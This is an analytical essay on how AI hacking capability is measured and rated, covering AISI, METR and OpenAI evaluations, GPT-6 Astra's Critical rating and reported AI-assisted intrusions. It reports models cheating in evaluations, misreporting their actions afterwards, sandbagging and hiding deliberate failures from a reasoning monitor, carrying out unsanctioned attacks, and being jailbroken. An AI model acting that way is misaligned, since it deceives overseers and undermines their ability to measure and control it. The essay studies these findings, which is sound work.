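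A strong model can probably work out most of the map for itself. But the prompt and the map changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Each figure is also an average of only two runs on one program, and results varied a great deal between runs. For some models, barely a third of the flaws found across two runs appeared in both. The 2% gain for GPT-5.5 is well within that variation, although its share of false reports also fell, so the extra help may have been somewhat useful.

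In a larger comparison of 24 combinations of model and software, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination found 60% of them over two runs, and 14% came from only one model. An attacker or defender who uses several models will therefore find more flaws than the best model's score suggests.

The feedback tool in SWE-Test also helped weaker models most. Shi and colleagues report that it raised the mean pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%, but the gains varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 went from 1.7% to 23.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.3% to 35.0%. Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 50.0% without feedback, gained only 5 points, or three tasks out of 60.

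Changing the whole harness made an even bigger difference. With feedback available, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 16.7% in its own developer's tool, and 3.7% in a general-purpose harness called Terminus 2. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% in Claude Code and none in Terminus 2. Each model had one try per task, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Testing only in Terminus 2 would have suggested that both models could do almost none of the work.

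The harness may still matter for the strongest models. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that GPT-5.5 mostly didn't need extra information to find flaws. But building an exploit is a different task, and GPT-5.5's one full success on ExploitBench came only in OpenAI's harness.

Harnesses also affect what unskilled people can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which novices and technical users had eight hours and could use leading models from August 2025 only as chatbots. They found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those tasks with an agent such as Claude Code. The models improved over the same period, so the change isn't due to the harness alone.

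### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model that refuses a task also scores zero on it. If a model could solve 80% of a set of tasks but refused nine out of ten requests, regardless of difficulty, it would score 8%. A tester who only counted flags would mistake a highly capable model for a weak one, and would discover the error when somebody found a way past the refusals.

This is why testers switch safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. OpenAI likewise gave METR, a non-profit that tests how much models can do on their own, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

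Removing safeguards doesn't help if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it recognises that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A model that can recognise a test can treat it differently, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, though it didn't report that the model had underperformed deliberately.

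Refusals and sandbagging can only lower a score, so they don't cast doubt on a model's success at a hard task. When a model fails, however, it may have refused or deliberately underperformed.

### Time horizons

A percentage score is hard to compare across benchmarks, so testers also describe models by the length of task they can complete. METR developed the method for software work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, one can write the chance of success as

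P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task in human time, and the model itself may finish much faster.

AISI applies the method to its own hacking tasks, usually with the 80% horizon and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9 times in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well ahead of both trends, and AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster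 trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' figures are fairly close. AISI calculated that METR's software horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. But similar methods may share the same faults, two of which are serious.

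The estimates depend heavily on the token budget. For the best models of mid-2026, AISI put the 80% horizon at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget for models released in the year before July 2026. If the horizon was still doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would have been doubling about every three months at 50 million.

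AISI has also been running out of hard tasks. In May its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI can't locate the point where success drops to 80% without tasks on which the model starts to fail, so the data fit a horizon of 15 hours about as well as one of 50.

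So the low cap keeps results comparable over time and makes models fail often enough for testers to measure them. AISI said in May that horizons were impossible to calculate without the cap. The 14-hour estimate that followed in July used a statistical method that restrains the curve where there is little data. That estimate is longer than the longest task AISI had in May, so it probably depends a good deal on the assumed shape of the curve. It is better read as a sign that the horizon is too long to measure well than as a measurement of 14 hours.

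METR's collection is larger but also has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, but only to 31. The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also raised its estimate of how long an expert would need for The Last Ones, which isn't part of the horizon calculation, from 14 hours in an early paper to 20 hours.

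### How often models cheat

In long runs, the summaries that replace an agent's earlier record can also lose its rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined such summaries in tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The summaries usually kept what the agent needed to finish its task, but they were more likely to drop the rules about how to do it and what to avoid, even though the instructions asked for lasting rules to be kept. Losing these rules could lead to more cheating in long runs, but the result doesn't prove that it does, because an agent can still follow a rule by chance after losing it.

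AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that wasn't the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

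People can't quickly read thousands of long records, so AISI had a language model review each run for cheating, including the tested model's reasoning where available. The researchers revised this reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to see how many it missed. It may still miss some, so AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums.

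The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates across 475 runs per model. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows, 67 runs against 37, is probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

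Asking the models afterwards what they had done wasn't a reliable check. They didn't always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding of the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. In one run, Sol questioned in its reasoning whether a step would break the rules, then took a different forbidden step.

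### Attempted and successful cheating

The rates in the table count attempts to cheat, including those where a model looks for the answer online, finds nothing, and then solves the task properly or fails it. An attempt inflates the score only if it works, earns credit the model wouldn't otherwise have earned, and isn't caught by the testers. Even if every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had met all three conditions, its success rate over those 475 runs would have been at most 14 percentage points too high. The true effect must be far smaller, although that limit excludes any cheating the reviewer missed.

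AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. These checks are good evidence that obvious cheating hasn't inflated the scores, but they can't rule out all cheating, because reviewers can only reject shortcuts they recognise, and a more capable model may find shortcuts that are harder to recognise. Testers also often have little time for careful reading before a model's release.

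Cheating in a hacking test can be hard to interpret as evidence of ability. An agent that breaks into the test software has used a real hacking skill, just not on the intended target. A real attacker has no rules to follow and would look up a published exploit. Testers are still right to reject such runs, because breaking into the test software doesn't show how well the model would do against the intended target. But a run they mark as a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is harmless, and some agents under test have gone on to reach outside systems.

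Newer models differ in how often they cheat, and a low rate in one kind of test is weak evidence about another. In a test with decoy targets, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in simulations that AISI reported the same month, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

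### Three estimates for one model

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these runs, and its estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision. These are the results that METR (2026) gives:

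| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 80% if they count them as successes, and 50% if they leave them out. The difference is larger in a time horizon estimate because a few long tasks largely determine where the curve falls.

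Each method has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure is likely to make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes the tasks on which the model cheated, and these may be unusually hard. In Sol's case, this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

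METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and behind Mythos. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The wording of the instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated, so another tester using different wording could have got different numbers from the same model.

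METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. That seems reasonable, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own measurements, and METR doesn't say how OpenAI counted cheating in them. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

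## Expert assessments and the ratings built on them

Before a major release, developers have to make the same kind of judgement that METR made about GPT-5.6 Sol. They turn benchmark scores, outside tests and security experts' opinions into a rating, because their safety frameworks tie extra precautions to ratings.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its two levels for hacking ability are High and Critical. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

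- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

No test score determines whether a model meets either condition. For biology, OpenAI publishes an indicative score for each test, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. It publishes no such scores for hacking, so a Critical rating depends on how its staff interpret the wording of the conditions.

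### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. A count also doesn't measure how much each system matters. A model that can break into the two most popular phone systems threatens far more people than one that can break into fifty obscure databases.

In the wording that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, the High level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so the two levels differ partly in the word "reasonably". Targets can be hardened to different degrees. A browser whose maker pays outsiders to attack it is hardened in a much stronger sense than a company server with current patches.

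The natural reading of "without human intervention" is that nobody helps with the hacking, though someone still has to choose the target and start the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the rating as meaning that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker requirement. An agent that a person corrects twice in forty hours would meet this requirement, but it would not be working without human intervention.

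### The thresholds of Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers set their thresholds in different places. These are the versions that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026, in paraphrase:

| Developer | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
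| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a corporate network that follows best practice, with every stage automated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |

Anthropic's wording is probably the easiest to satisfy, because a model that only enhances a skilled attacker's work could meet it. A hacking test alone can't show whether a model meets Google's, which also requires an estimate of how many attacks would follow and how much harm they would do. Meta's is the most concrete, because it compares the cost of an automated attack with the price of criminal services and, for Cyber 2, specifies flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

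The same model can therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. GPT-6 Astra could certainly enhance a skilled attacker's work. It is less clear that its success on Zero Energy would satisfy Cyber 1, because a company following best practice would have somebody watching the network.

Meta still used the two outcomes in May 2026, when it rated a small open-weight coding model in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The model solved 10 of Cybench's 40 puzzles within ten attempts each. It did not take full control of any of ten practice machines, and it solved one of 12 private exploit tasks. Three models that anyone could already download did about as well or better, so Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the model.

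Meta's comparison is a good reason to think that the release added little danger. But it can't show how much danger existing models already posed, which OpenAI's threshold is at least meant to measure. Meta's tests also gave the model only 15 minutes per attempt and basic tools, and Meta didn't retrain it to remove its refusals, though anyone who downloads it can. Meta acknowledges these limits. They probably don't matter for a model this weak, but the same tests would badly understate a stronger model's abilities.

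### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The announcement was a much weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached Critical, but OpenAI began to apply stricter precautions immediately.

This makes sense if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Let p be the probability that the model really is Critical, H the harm from wrongly treating it as safe, and D the cost of wrongly treating it as dangerous. Precautions are worth taking when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which is the same as

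p > D / (D + H)

If H is nine times D, the developer should act once p exceeds 10%. OpenAI hasn't published such a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt it took to trigger the August precautions.

By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence and assigned the rating. It had retired two tests it used for the High level, its own capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, because models now solved nearly all of both. Astra clearly outscored its predecessor on some of the newer tests. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs were privately written, so memorization is unlikely to explain the score.

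Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges built on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so this is good evidence that Astra can exploit flaws nobody had reported. But the software was only a first layer of defence, and an attacker who got through it in OpenAI's real systems would still face several more.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. OpenAI describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. The noze company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 100% counts the best of five attempts at each flaw.

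The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra work on real products. They gave it source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it what to achieve. They could supervise for safety and check the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

After 29 hours Astra had escaped a widely used browser's sandbox and could run code on the computer itself. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

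Both targets were hardened by any ordinary standard, at least after the browser test switched to the official release. The work was also close to autonomous. The experts stepped in when they saw that the first browser target was too easy, but only to make the task harder.

"Many" has much less support. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" evaluations of this kind but describes only two. Readers can't tell whether Astra failed on other products, or how many attempts the two successes took. OpenAI also withholds the products' names to protect their users. Deciding whether the first condition is met therefore requires judging whether a model able to break into these two products could break into many others. Two successes don't prove that it could, though it is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use.

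### Why Irregular's finding looks different

Irregular tested the same model with its own tasks. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
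| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. The difficulty grades weren't very good predictions, since Sol did about equally well at the first three, so they matter less than the overall gain. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date phone. It also took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack.

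Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, while OpenAI's rating requires success against hardened ones. "Fully hardened" is probably the stricter standard, but Irregular doesn't define the phrase. If it refers to the seven Elite challenges, failure on all seven is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%.

The amount of effort may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's browser test ran for 41 hours at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, and the firm doesn't give its time limits.

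The findings are therefore compatible. The official release of a widely used browser is among the most hardened consumer software, so it would be wrong to infer from Irregular's tests that Astra can't defeat such targets. But the seven Elite failures, and the many unsolved Medium and Hard challenges, are a reason to doubt that it can defeat most of them.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. Constantin reports that on 1 December AISI said its results on Zero Energy supported the rating for both models. This evidence bears on the second condition, because the models had to find and carry out an attack on a whole network. A model needs to meet only one condition, so success here would justify the rating even if two products aren't "many".

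AISI's support isn't conclusive, because Zero Energy is a single network without a security team and the models had a head start. But AISI had nothing to gain from a surprisingly high score, and it seems to have been surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### What the rating changed

A Critical rating requires stronger protection both during a model's development and before its release. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies, restricted access to them, and monitored all of Astra's tool use so that staff could stop a run. It suspended work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and its release for several weeks, though some of the training delay resulted from a breach at another company, Hugging Face, that didn't involve Astra.

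The rating level affects how OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High rather than Critical, and released them later in September with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI gave access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completes 92% of requests to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, up from 2.4% without it. For cyber red-teaming, in which defenders test systems by attacking them with permission, the rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still leaves some limits in place, and Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests even with the access.

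These figures also show how much depends on the approval process, since an attacker who takes over a Daybreak Blue account wouldn't need to trick the model into building most exploits. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Such restrictions can also exclude people who should have access. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model that spring, but CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not.

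### The other 8.5%

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's main test of cyber jailbreaks, so it gave unsafe help with the other 8.5% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.6%).

The 8.5% figure doesn't measure how many criminals would get what they want from Astra. Other AI models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so most real requests would be easier to refuse. OpenAI tested the model alone, but the public product has additional filters that can block an answer, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps trying. A criminal who got unsafe help with one request would still have much more to do to complete an attack.

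A 91.5% average refusal rate doesn't mean that a determined attacker will fail 91.5% of the time, because attackers can try again. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, but once someone finds a method that works, they can reuse it and share it. An average refusal rate can't measure whether anyone can find such a method, which matters most.

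OpenAI looked for such methods separately, testing the model together with its other safeguards. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with building exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside organisations found none that met OpenAI's standard for a serious jailbreak. That is encouraging, but someone may still find another, given AISI's record of defeating safeguards.

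The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI says older models are expected to score lower because the prompts were written to beat them. Half of the prompts also came from attackers that OpenAI had used in Astra's training. The improvement is probably real, though, because the other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training.

### Can developers rate their own models fairly?

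OpenAI chose most of the tests for Astra, ran them and interpreted the results, and an alarming result also brings it publicity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports the rating and also mentions that nearly 130 companies had recently backed an OpenAI-led cyber defence initiative.

But the rating contributed to weeks of delay and left OpenAI with a product that refuses much legitimate work. OpenAI also published results that make for poor advertising, such as the failures on hardened targets in Irregular's tests and the likely contamination of the ExploitBench score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Patience (2026) points out another such result, a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

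Outside testing is a better answer to the objection. Irregular and AISI used their own targets, and both found that Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview likewise supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance. Neither tester is completely independent, and Irregular praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in the article that reports its results. The tests are also better evidence for the size of the improvement than for the claim that Astra crossed a loosely worded threshold. Still, publicity probably does not explain much of the rating.

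Underrating is the more worrying possibility. A developer in a hurry has a motive to rate a model just below the threshold, and a low rating depends on failures, which are easier to produce than successes. The model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows only that it can hide deliberate failures, not that it tends to. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence than it used to be. Outside tests that confirm a high rating don't show whether developers have rated other models too low.

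### Risk models instead of a single line

A capability threshold also leaves out most of what determines harm, such as who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating these factors explicitly with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. They illustrate the method with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Their factors include how realistic AI makes the messages, how well it tailors them to the victim, how many it lets an attacker send and how well defences filter them.

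A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 1% of the time if a model's safeguards hold and 20% of the time if they fail, and that the safeguards fail 10% of the time. The overall chance of success is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

If someone then publishes a jailbreak and the safeguards fail half the time, the chance more than triples to 10.5%. The model's ability hasn't changed, so its rating on a capability threshold wouldn't change either.

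Investigators can also use the network to reason from a successful attack back to its likely cause. Under the original numbers, if an attack succeeds, the probability that the safeguards had failed is 2 ÷ 2.9, or about 69%. Investigators can apply this reasoning to real incidents to learn which protection needs attention, and then revise the estimates.

OpenAI already does part of this work. For Astra, it considered how much the model reduces the skill, time, money and effort an attacker needs to cause each of three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. But it hasn't published probabilities, so outsiders can't see which assumptions matter most.

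Reliable inputs are hard to find, because nobody has good data on how often attackers defeat a new model's safeguards, and expert guesses can look more precise than they are. A developer could also adjust the guesses until the result is acceptable for release, though outsiders could at least challenge a published guess more easily than a word like "many". Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to set a threshold for whether a 2.9% chance is acceptable.

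## Evidence from defenders and from real attacks

Better inputs for such risk estimates would have to come from outside the laboratory. Some can come from defenders who have tried the models on their own systems and from investigators who have studied real intrusions. Their evidence can also help show whether a model's test scores predict what people can do with it.

### A trial in the British government

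In June 2026, teams from nine UK government organisations began weekly meetings where they used frontier models to search government code for unknown flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, chose code that departments had already published because staff could share it with the model providers after little extra review. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

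The organisers let each team build its own harness. One team passed every project through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked the agents' results by hand. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models treat the output as leads and combine separate weaknesses into possible routes of attack.

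After a month the teams had 407 findings. The critical ones included weaknesses that would have let an outsider bypass a login or run code on a government machine, and the departments fixed all of these. Fewer than 407 of the findings were new, since departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Staff time was probably the larger expense and certainly what slowed the work, because agents produced suspected flaws far faster than people could check them. Badly focused runs used tokens on unimportant code, and weak filtering left more for already stretched security teams to check. Confirmed flaws then had to go through the departments' usual repair process, much as they do for open-source maintainers.

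The centre concluded that the harness matters more than the model, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. If so, a large gap between two models' benchmark scores may matter little for scanning code. The trial wasn't a controlled comparison, though, because the teams used different tools on different code. It also provides little evidence about building exploits, where models have differed most in laboratory tests.

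Anyone could have read this code and run the same search for a similar price. Yet the departments found no evidence in the records they checked that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. This is mildly reassuring, but a careful intruder might have left no trace in those records.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of malicious use. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days tracing it. The company attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attacks, words the attribution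 more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic inferred its figure of 80 to 90% automation from the volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, thousands of requests arrived at a rate of several per second, too fast for a person typing instructions. Claude also read far more data than it wrote. Anthropic concluded that the model was sorting stolen material, because explaining things to a human reader would have produced more text.

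This is good evidence of automation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the person did at most 14% of the work, but the framework attacked only after that approval. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

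Claude made mistakes that wasted the attackers' time. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, much as maintainers have to check bug reports, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better models could remove this obstacle, and so could automatic checks, since trying a password shows at once whether it works.

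The main objection to the account is that outsiders can't verify it. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, for other investigators to look for. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who made a similar complaint about a later Anthropic report. Anthropic also sells AI and used the case to argue that defenders need it. None of this makes the account false, and a company trying to advertise Claude would have reason not to admit that it had helped spies.

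How much AI helped the attackers is also in doubt. They mostly used standard, freely available security tools, and wrote their own code to connect these tools to Claude. A well-funded group of human hackers could probably have entered some of the same networks without AI. Claude's clearest contribution was to let a few people work on many targets at once.

### Newer cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of its cases are detailed enough to compare with the earlier campaign.

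| Operators | Organisations targeted | Organisations entered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

The hacktivist's success rate of at least a third is striking for someone working alone. But the targets were political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, many of which are probably easier to break into than a bank or a major technology company. The table also includes only what Anthropic could observe, so it is a poor basis for ranking the groups.

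All of these operators used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the models with the highest test scores. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. That may be because restricted access and safeguards worked, because Anthropic missed some misuse, or because attackers were doing well enough without these models.

Most of the attacks began in familiar ways, with stolen credentials, phishing or systems that had not been updated. But the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites, against at least four victims. The Chinese-speaking group found several zero-days in a security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. In another workflow, agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though, as with the searches of open-source software, some of these may not be real flaws.

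Anthropic says the larger change was in speed and labour. One criminal group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian-speaking group had agents check its malware against security products and rebuild any malware the products detected. A defender who used to gain weeks by publishing a new detection rule might now gain much less time.

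Developers can establish AI use directly, because they hold records of what the user asked and what the model did. Victims have much weaker evidence, since they see only fast, competent activity that an ordinary script might also produce. But a developer sees only the part of the operation that passes through its own model, and some of that record is the model's own unreliable account of its success. Stolen API keys, the credentials that let programs use a model, can also disguise who is using the model. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

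The newer cases are easier to check than the 2025 campaign because Anthropic released some technical traces, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods in July. Anthropic also warns that it chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations are.

OpenAI's October 2026 threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is about influence campaigns that used fake journalists and a think tank, so it adds no evidence about hacking.

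### Google's fully automated attack

In November 2026 Google made a stronger claim than Anthropic had. Its analysts believed they had found the first intrusion in which no human took part at any stage, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The attackers' system monitored security fixes for widely used software, worked out which flaws the fixes repaired, and wrote and ran exploits for those flaws. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education as targets.

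Google's investigators had recovered parts of the system, including code and a configuration file, so they didn't have to infer automation from speed alone. These files are strong evidence of what the attackers built, but somewhat weaker evidence that nobody intervened during a particular attack. People also still had to build the system and give it access to models. The evidence for attribution is weaker still, because it relies on Russian-language comments in the code, which anyone could have written, and Google named no group or state.

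The system attacked flaws that already had fixes, so its victims would be organisations that were slow to install them. This fits the NCSC's observation that the recent attacks using AI had involved no new weaknesses. The first fully automated attack on record therefore didn't require the abilities that tests of zero-day discovery measure.

Google has a wider view of attacks than most AI developers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on the use of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins for victims. Google can therefore study some attacks through both the attacker's use of Gemini and the investigation of the victim's break-in. But it can't see conversations with other companies' models, and Mandiant sees only the victims who ask for its help.

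In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that every attacker now uses AI in some capacity and has benefited. If he is right, finding AI in an attack does little to explain why the attack succeeded. A more useful detail from the same research is that agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

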